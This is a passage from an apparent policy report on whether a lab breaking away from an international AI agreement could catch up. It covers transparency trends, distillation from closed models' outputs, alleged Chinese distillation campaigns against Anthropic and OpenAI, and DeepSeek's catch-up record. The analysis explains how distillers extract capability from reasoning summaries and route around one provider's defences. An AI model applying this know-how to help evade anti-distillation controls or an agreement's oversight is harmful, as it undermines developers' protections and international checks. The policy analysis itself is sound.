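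The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the most systematic evidence on the industry, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. AlgeriaTech reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18 between 2024 and 2025. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies are most secretive about training data, compute, and what happens after release. A breakaway lab would most want to know about the first two.

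Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition has different questions and includes some companies for the first time, so the averages are not strictly comparable. The rankings are better evidence. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first place to sixth and OpenAI from second to fifth.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped giving sizes for several of their biggest models. The United Nations University points out that reported sizes have stayed near a trillion weights for three years, while outside estimates of training compute have kept climbing.

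Academic publishing has changed less. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the industry-funded share of papers at top AI conferences rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, and has since fallen by 14%, to a little under 10%. This is weak evidence about frontier labs in particular, because the count includes any paper with industry funding. Stanford HAI reports that the total number of AI papers is still growing.

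Much of the openness has moved to other companies, many of them Chinese. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. But according to Epoch AI, Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models in 2025 after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba kept its best models closed and Meta backed away from the open strategy Mark Zuckerberg had championed a year earlier. The supply of strong open models depends on decisions by a handful of companies, and an agreement that included the United States and China would bind most of them.

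### If publication stopped on the day of an agreement

A breakaway lab would keep everything already public. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Even if hosting sites in member countries deleted their copies, anyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

If publication stopped, a breakaway lab would lose whatever other labs would have released next. On 1 January 2026, leading open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 146 on Epoch AI's index, and the best closed model scored about 154. By 20 April, Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2.6, which scored nearly 152. By downloading it, a breakaway lab would have covered about two-thirds of the distance to the 1 January frontier in under four months. If publication had stopped on 1 January, the lab would have had to do that work itself.

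It would also lose new papers. Papers normally help followers less than one might think, because the leaders read them too. For this reason, Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas does much to close a tenfold gap in compute. Under a halt, the leaders could no longer use new ideas to build stronger models, which strengthens the draft agreement's case for restricting research as well as training runs.

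Losing the ongoing maintenance of free software would matter less. Volunteers and companies now fix bugs in PyTorch and adapt it to each new chip. A lab with smuggled chips made before the halt could use the last public version for years, but it would have to adapt it to newer chips itself.

The public record would also never include the frontier labs' unpublished work from the last months before the halt, including any models they had trained but not released. The founders would have to supply this work from memory.

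## What a lab can learn from another model's outputs

A model's answers reflect some of the work that went into it, including work its developer never published. Anyone who can use the model can collect its answers and train another model on them. Most people call this distillation, with the stronger model as the "teacher" and the other as the "student". The word originally meant a narrower method, which a breakaway lab could use only if it could inspect the teacher.

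### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean defined knowledge distillation in 2015 as a way of training a student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A recent version comes from Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*. Written out for one token, their loss is:

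L = 0.9 × Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) ÷ q(w)) − 0.1 × ln q(w*)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for word w, q(w) is the student's, and w* is the word that comes next in the text. The first part adds up the disagreement over all words and is zero when the two models agree exactly. The second part is the ordinary pre-training loss, which depends only on w*.

Suppose the text is "She poured the milk into the cup" and only three words could come last. The "push" on each word is how much one training step raises or lowers the student model's score for it.

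| Last word | Teacher | Student | Push from ordinary training | Push from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.14 |
| glass | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.07 |
| bowl | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.21 |

The first part of the loss is 0.121 and the second is 0.693, so L = 0.9 × 0.121 + 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.178. Ordinary training makes "glass" less likely only because this sentence ends in "cup", while distillation makes it more likely because the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. The student therefore learns more from each word of text and needs fewer words.

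Panferov and colleagues tested how much this saves. Their teacher was Apertus, an open model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. They ran 1.7 trillion tokens of text through it and stored its 256 highest probabilities for each token, which took 1.5 petabytes of disk. They then used these probabilities to train three students with about 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion weights.

According to the paper's compute table, running the teacher took 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP and training the three students took 3.0 × 10^22, which together are about 12% of the compute used to train the teacher. (The paper's text gives a lower total, which doesn't match the table.) The largest student averaged 61.5 on six standard tests, against 60.9 for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and 65.0 for the teacher. Even counting all the compute used to run the teacher, the largest student took about a third as much compute as SmolLM3.

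Some of the saving may come from the data, since the students were trained on only the most carefully filtered part of Apertus's training text. The calculation also leaves out what it took to build the teacher, so only a lab that already has one saves this much. With open weights, any lab can run the teacher and read every probability it assigns. Companies that sell access to closed models generally show customers little more than the finished text.

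### Training on written answers

An outsider therefore has to use a closed model's text. She gathers questions, sends them to the teacher, discards answers that fail a check, and trains the student to predict the rest word by word. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" describes this better than "distillation". Each answer shows the words the teacher chose but not the full set of probabilities. In the milk example, about 60 answers in 100 would end in "cup" and 30 in "glass", so the student could still roughly learn the teacher's probabilities from many more examples.

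Training on another model's outputs is now common practice in China. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents found that the method had spread from universities into industry (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because one expensive query can be used many times.

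The best-known results come from DeepSeek, which used its own R1 to train smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI puts the training material at about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. That count is of written examples, which an outsider could also have collected, although Epoch says in one note that the smaller models learned from R1's probabilities.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
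|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH is a set of competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's. GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four answer choices, so guessing would score 25%. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better than guessing on GPQA. A likely reason is that GPQA depends more on knowing facts, which a small model has less room to store.

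All the student models had finished pre-training before they were trained on any of R1's output. The table is good evidence that a few billion tokens can improve a pre-trained model's reasoning, but it can't show that those tokens could replace pre-training.

### What the teacher's reasoning adds

Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A student model can train on this reasoning, called a trace, as well as on the teacher's answer.

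Companies often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models still gained some ability from the summaries that commercial frontier models provide, and it warns against assuming that summarising is enough to prevent distillation.

Training a model on another model's truncated reasoning can work worse than leaving the reasoning out. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a student model learned to carry out tasks on websites from a teacher model's outputs. The student completed 41.5% of a standard set of tasks after training on the teacher's full reasoning, and 33.6% after training with the reasoning removed. When the researchers cut each passage of reasoning off after 500 characters, success fell to 31.0%, and at 250 characters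 it fell to 26.8%. They suspect that the student learned to stop mid-thought. In another trial, they gave the teacher a larger budget for thinking, and the student's success fell to 24.4%. They attribute this to the teacher doing more of its reasoning out of sight and writing less of it down.

A complete trace with a correct answer can still teach a student model poorly if it skips steps or is written in a way the student can't easily learn to reproduce. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes a system that edits the student's own attempts and keeps the versions that best help a copy of the student reach the right answer. Someone therefore has to decide which questions to ask, which answers to keep and how to check the results.

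### How much compute it might save

Epoch AI guesses that training on a frontier model's outputs can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold. It calls the evidence patchy, and the R1 results show why. On MATH, models trained on R1's outputs matched models that would have needed at least hundreds of times more pre-training compute. On GPQA, the saving was only several-fold. A lab that judged by MATH would greatly overestimate its gains.

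Epoch AI has two other pieces of evidence. Olmo 3 did better than the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method, so this is an upper limit on how much data distillation saved. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they learned from, judging by how fast they run, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. These are savings in data and model size, which don't convert easily into savings in compute.

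Several-fold seems a reasonable guess for a lab that wants a smaller model with most of the teacher's skills. That guess is less reliable for a lab that wants a model as broad as the teacher, because all the examples involve some loss.

### The allegations against Chinese labs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of breaking its terms of service to train on the outputs of Claude, its family of models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges, concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

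Other American companies made similar claims. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation, and Google reported similar attempts on Gemini, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

Many commentators were unsympathetic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits and that it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

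The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had expanded its accusations in September to seven Chinese labs and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the figures for Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The last column of the table below is a rough conversion, explained afterward.

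| Company | Exchanges Anthropic alleges | When | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported February 2026 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reported February 2026 | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported February 2026 | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.5 trillion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 230 billion |
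| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 121 billion |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June to July 2026 | 34 billion |

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calling distillation the "core" of six Chinese companies' strategy. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 didn't come out until August. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so.

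Moonshot AI has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Reuters reported that Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to hold back Chinese AI models.

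OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and attributed its core to people linked to Moonshot AI. A month later, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK points out that nobody has published server logs or training data that would let outsiders check the claims. Nearly all the numbers come from companies that compete with the accused, and Anthropic uses them to argue for tighter chip export controls.

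### What those volumes could have taught

Lambert suggested that an exchange might contain about 10,000 tokens, and the conversion to tokens uses that figure, as Epoch AI did for MiniMax. In coding work, much of that could be files and earlier messages resent with each request, so there may be far less new material.

If the conversion is roughly right, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges gave it about 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used to train Qwen models on R1's outputs. That is enough to improve a few skills but far too little to account for a whole model's abilities. MiniMax's share is over 30 times the size of the R1 dataset, and Lambert thinks about 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Alibaba's total would be about 9% of the 17 trillion tokens that Arcee used to pre-train Trinity Large. It could have shaped much of a model's post-training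 and perhaps some of the later stages of pre-training.

A lab could not have learned from any of these volumes of output how to keep thousands of chips working together, which data to start with, or which architecture works at scale. Those details don't appear in a chatbot's answers unless the lab asks for engineering help. Infobae reports that Alibaba also asked for such help, using Claude to develop training infrastructure and research model design, which is closer to hiring an engineer than to distillation.

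An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much any distillation campaign helped. The accused companies still trail the American labs whose models they allegedly distilled. On 1 December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones. Chinese companies also have far fewer chips, so the lag alone isn't enough to determine how much distillation contributed.

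### What distillation leaves out

A model trained on another model's outputs usually has fewer abilities than the original. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller could keep the same broad range of abilities. It also says that distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in general use, and that OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

Epoch AI expects that a lab would still have to do its own reinforcement learning. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A strong outside model can help with reinforcement learning by writing tasks and grading attempts, as Anthropic says Claude did for DeepSeek.

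A student model trained to imitate a teacher can normally do no better than match it, because the loss rewards copying the teacher's probabilities, mistakes included. In one small exception, the largest Apertus student narrowly beat its teacher on one of the six tests, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, but it trailed by 1 to 11 points on the other five. A lab can also surpass any single teacher on particular tasks by keeping only correct answers, combining several teachers, or continuing with reinforcement learning. These methods depend on reliable checks, so a lab that couldn't judge answers well would gain much less.

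### If the owners cut off access

This ceiling would matter less for a breakaway lab than for today's followers, because the lab's target would have stopped advancing. If the owner of the best model still sold access abroad, the lab could use that model as a teacher for years without falling further behind.

Distillation would mostly save the work of writing good examples and deciding what a good answer looks like, because the teacher model's developer has already done it. In this report's low staffing estimate, it might remove a few of the ten people in post-training. It would probably remove none of the three who must have done the job before, since someone has to notice when the collected data is training the wrong behavior into the model. The systems and cluster teams would stay the same size.

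The lab could not count on that access. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it claims, on early evidence, that new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. The measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which the company calls "the most valuable kind of data" for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. That fits the experiment with website tasks, in which the student did best after training on full traces.

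The cut may not be decisive, because Anthropic can measure only the collection it detects, and a 99% cut to Alibaba's alleged 1.5 trillion tokens would still leave 15 billion, nearly four times the R1 dataset. Sources cited by IBTimes UK said the restrictions pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI. One company's defences therefore achieve little if its rivals remain easier to use. An agreement could do better, because only a handful of companies own frontier models and member governments could require all of them to stop selling to the lab's host country. But the governments could not take back answers already collected.

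Open-weight models would remain available as teachers, and they are easier to learn from because the lab could see all their reasoning and output probabilities. A lab with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro could run it or train it further, so it would distil from it only to build a model of its own design, perhaps one better suited to its chips. Thinking Machines did something similar when it used data from Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of training Inkling.

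If The Information's report is right, the open models already contain some of what their developers learned from closed ones, and a breakaway lab would get that by downloading them. But a new model trained only on the open models' outputs would probably be no better than those models. To close the remaining gap of roughly three to eight months, the lab would need its own reinforcement learning and people who knew how to run it.

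## DeepSeek and the other fast followers

Every successful spin-out described earlier started with people who had worked at a leading lab, but DeepSeek started with almost none. Even so, 18 months after its founding it released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best on public tests. Other Chinese companies have since done something similar. Their record is evidence on whether a breakaway lab needs 13 to 46 experienced people, or whether able engineers can learn the work by doing it.

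### A trading firm with its own chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer's co-founder Liang Wenfeng, an engineering graduate of Zhejiang University, spent some of the fund's profits on computing. By 2020 the fund had a cluster of about 1,100 GPUs, and in 2021 it began building another with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, roughly ten times as many as Meta used to train OPT. The United States restricted sales of A100s to China in 2022. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's money, so the new lab didn't have to look for investors or customers.

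High-Flyer's engineers had been running large clusters for about three years before DeepSeek published a language model. Trading models are far smaller than language models, but running the clusters would have taught the engineers much of what cluster operations staff need to know.

### From the first model to V4

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) counts the people credited on five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and January 2025. The table combines these counts with compute figures. The figures for the first two models assume six operations per weight per token, and the others are Epoch AI estimates. The last two columns rely on DeepSeek's own tests, which are more favorable to its models than outsiders' tests.

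| Model | Date | Names on the paper | Final run (FLOP) | Closed model it roughly matched | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 86 | 8 × 10^23 | GPT-3.5 | 13 |
| V2 | May 2024 | 156 | 10^24 | Compared mainly with open models | – |
| Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 39 | 1.3 × 10^24 | GPT-4 Turbo, on coding | 7 |
| V3 | December 2024 | 197 | 3.4 × 10^24 | GPT-4o | 7 |
| R1 | January 2025 | About 200 | 4.0 × 10^24 | o1 | 1 |
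| V4 Pro | April 2026 | Nearly 300 in research and engineering | Too recent for Epoch AI's list | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 |

The count for V4 comes from TechNode (2026), which reported that the list includes several people who have left. DeepSeek has since released an update, V4.1.

The earlier counts include about 30 people who labelled data and 17 or 18 in business and compliance. The research and engineering lists alone grew from 107 names for V2 to 150 for V3. The high case of this reference's staffing estimate is also 150 people, but it assumed tens of thousands of chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048. Either the estimate is too low or DeepSeek credits people who spent most of their time on other projects. The R1 paper marks only 18 of its 194 contributors as core.

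DeepSeek tried its main design ideas on V2 before using them at a larger scale. A model generating text keeps a record of every earlier token, and on long texts this record takes up much of a chip's memory. One of DeepSeek's ideas was to compress this record, which made it 93.3% smaller in V2. V2 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 21 billion of its 236 billion weights for each token. It cost 42.5% less to train than DeepSeek's first large model and performed much better.

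V3 reused both ideas with about three times the compute. DeepSeek reported that the run had no irrecoverable loss spikes and that its staff never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. The PaLM and OPT runs had gone much less smoothly. DeepSeek could read about those runs but still had to carry out its own, so the smoothness of the V3 run is some of the best evidence that its staff had learned the craft.

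DeepSeek's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million, the source of the widely repeated $6 million figure. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars. The two figures are compatible, because the smaller one covers only the final run, and a lab also has to pay for its chips and trial runs.

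### Copying o1

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length before answering, and that they became more accurate with more training and more time to think. It didn't publish the method, and it showed users only a summary of the reasoning.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online 69 days later, on 20 November. OpenAI gave developers the full o1 on 17 December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper in which it claimed results comparable to the 17 December version of o1.

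DeepSeek already had a suitable training method, called GRPO, which it had published in February 2024 in a paper about mathematics. The model attempts the same question several times and a program checks each answer. Training then strengthens each attempt according to how it did compared with the others:

adjusted score = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one of four attempts is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct attempt gets an adjusted score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Earlier methods trained a second model to predict how well each attempt should do, which used much more memory.

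DeepSeek first applied this to V3's base model without showing it any examples of good reasoning. The result, R1-Zero, learned to reason well, but it mixed languages and its writing was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a small set of well-written examples at the start and trained in several stages.

How long the copy took depends on how the lag is measured. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that labs release models at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier models. R1 scored 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI gives o1-mini 136.6 and o1 142.7 in a slightly different edition of the index. R1 came out 130 days after o1-mini and 34 days after o1. A straight line between the two models' scores reaches R1's score in late October 2024, a lag of 87 days. About three months is probably the fairest single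 figure.

This measures the time between releases, but OpenAI's real lead was longer. Press reports described an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* as early as November 2023. OpenAI announced o3, a stronger model, a month before R1 came out. Epoch AI found that no Chinese model had passed o3's score by December 2025.

R1 also took much less compute to train. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI compares R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP with a guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute.

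### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

Zegart and Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution studied where DeepSeek's researchers had learned their skills. In February 2025 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, for all 223 people credited on the five papers and recorded every institution listed in each person's publications. They found records for 211 people and institutions for 201.

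Of those 201 authors, 111 (55%) had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had been at an American one, 31 of them for one year. The Hoover Institution (2026) repeated the analysis after V3.2 and V4, when the number of authors had grown to 356. Of the 271 with known institutions, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers in China.

For a breakaway lab, the number of them who had worked at a frontier lab matters more. The 2025 study lists 65 American institutions, and Google, with one author, is the only one that builds frontier models. OpenAlex still placed that author at Google in 2025, so its record may combine two people with the same name.

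Such confusion seems common in the data. The list also links DeepSeek authors to Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a health-care company in Florida. It shows Liang moving back and forth between China and the United States, although published profiles describe a career spent in China. These errors mostly add foreign institutions, so the true share trained entirely in China may be higher than 55%. But OpenAlex misses foreign internships and master's degrees that led to no publication, so the share could also be lower. "More than half" is probably right, but a more precise figure isn't reliable.

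The study also argues that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press had assumed. The 31 people on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the people who wrote a document about OpenAI's o1. This is weaker evidence, because citations measure academic work rather than the ability to manage a large training run, and merged records inflate the counts. The 2026 update also gives the earlier median as roughly 700 without explaining the change.

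### Researchers who came back from America

The Hoover researchers conclude that the United States trains Chinese researchers who then leave. Their sample doesn't give good evidence for this because it contains only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so it would almost never include a researcher who stayed in America.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) avoids this problem by following the same people over time. It starts with a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Exactly 100 of them had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

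Pay may be part of the reason. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

The ten who went back were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to start Moonshot AI in 2023.

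China's largest technology companies have also hired directly from American labs. In early 2025 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, recruited Wu Yonghui, who had spent about 17 years at Google, to run basic research in its AI group, Seed. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, and made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Each man's contribution is hard to isolate because both companies were also hiring many other people and buying chips. Both moves came after DeepSeek's V3, so they can't explain how a Chinese company first got close to the frontier.

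Chinese companies now recruit DeepSeek's staff too. According to Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*, Guo Daya, a key contributor to R1, joined ByteDance for a reported 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year. Wang Bingxuan went to Tencent, and Luo Fuli, a key developer of V2, now leads the AI team at the phone maker Xiaomi. All three were among the 31 people credited on all of the first five papers. DeepSeek still produced V4, just as OpenAI kept going after losing staff to Anthropic. Liang nevertheless made investors promise not to poach his employees or fund competing spin-outs.

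### Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and Xiaomi

At least four Chinese companies besides DeepSeek have trained models with similar amounts of compute. In the table, the employee numbers for Z.ai and MiniMax come from the documents they published before listing their shares, and the compute estimates come from Epoch AI.

| Company | People | Final run (FLOP) | Standing against American models |
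|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Over 150 credited on Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 (Kimi K2) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored just below a model five months older |
| Z.ai | Nearly 900 employees in 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 (GLM-4.5) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) level with a model six months older |
| MiniMax | Nearly 400 employees in 2025 | 4.3 × 10^24 (MiniMax-M1) | No score on Epoch AI's index by December 2025 |
| Alibaba | Team size undisclosed | 4.8 × 10^24 (Qwen3) | Qwen3 (July 2025) scored just below o3, three months older |

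The four runs, like those for V3 and R1, each used between 3 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 in 2023. These companies use much less compute than American labs. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Z.ai has been building language models the longest. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it as Zhipu AI in 2019, and it released its first GLM language model in March 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT became popular. It released a model with 130 billion weights in August 2022. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert says the simplest explanation for the company's results is this long experience, its close ties to Tsinghua and its supply of eager graduates. He doesn't think distillation was the main factor. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says it improved the model only by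 doing much more post-training, with more practice environments, more varied tasks and more compute. A lab can't get those environments, or the software to run them at scale, by copying another model's answers.

But Lambert also reports that American data companies are selling products to Chinese labs, possibly including the same reinforcement learning environments that the leading American labs use.

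Skill in building large language models can now spread quickly inside China. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, was late to start building them, so it put a DeepSeek veteran in charge of the work.

### Is the gap closing?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro soon after its release. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about two months behind the best American ones. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind and roughly equal to GPT-5.

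CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. It gives each model an ability score C and each question a difficulty D, and fits them so that the chance of a correct answer is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D − C) ÷ 400))

V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a question that V4 gets right half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%.

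The two verdicts differ because they rest on different tests. On three public sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On abstract puzzles that the public can't see, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Developers can prepare only for public tests, so the eight-month estimate is more believable. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also runs the chip export controls, so it is not a neutral judge. But it chose its tests in advance and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores.

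Results for later models are similar or slightly better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which is six months older, and on hacking tasks level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. AISI puts the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. However, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found Moonshot AI's newest model significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models.

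In Epoch AI's longer series, which covers 2023 to 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The lag was longest in early 2024, when no Chinese company had yet matched GPT-4. The 80,000 Hours estimate for December 2026, six and a half months, is almost the same as the average. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so these figures largely measure the same thing as the lag of open models, which Epoch AI put at four months for early 2026.

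Some comparisons make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a difference of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. Such a percentage is little help in estimating how far apart the models are in time. For instance, adding 10,000 points to every score on CAISI's scale would not change any prediction, but it would shrink the percentage gap between any two models to almost nothing.

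Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, has said that the gap between Chinese and American models may be "actually widening", and Epoch AI's index gave this some support. The best Chinese score stayed at about 145 from July to December 2025, while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. Chinese companies then improved quickly, and in early 2026 the gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points, about the same as the gap between the two countries at the end of 2025.

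Lambert gives another reason to think that public scores make the followers look closer to the leading labs than they are. He estimates that Z.ai releases a model days after finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often spend months testing theirs, so public comparisons leave out the two American labs' newest models.

### Did they learn the craft or borrow it?

One reading of this record is that able people without frontier-lab experience can learn to build a near-frontier model in a few years. The strongest evidence is that at most one DeepSeek author has a recorded link to a leading American lab. V3's smooth training run and the invention of GRPO also support this reading, because neither could have come from copying other models' answers. Several Chinese labs also reached roughly the same level, which would be unlikely if DeepSeek had simply been lucky with a few brilliant people. CAISI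 described an earlier Moonshot AI model as a sign of growing depth in China's AI industry.

The other reading is that the followers depend on published work, other companies' models and years of their own practice. They did not invent the transformer, scaling laws or reasoning models, and American companies accuse several of them of distilling from closed models. High-Flyer had thousands of chips before DeepSeek existed, and Z.ai had been building language models for more than four years when it released GLM-4.5. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier between 2023 and 2025 was American, so the followers have not yet shown that they could reach the frontier without other labs to follow.

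The o1 case is the closest thing to a test, because OpenAI hid both its method and most of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek still reproduced the main result in about three months, using a method it had published before o1 came out. OpenAI's announcement had shown that the approach worked at scale, and V3's training data may have contained text written by OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek had to develop the know-how for the reinforcement learning itself.

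The two readings also agree on a good deal, since people learn a craft through years of practice. They disagree about how much the followers would have achieved if the leaders had published nothing and sold nothing. That question matters less under a halt, because a breakaway lab would keep everything already public and would only need to match an existing model, which DeepSeek has been good at.

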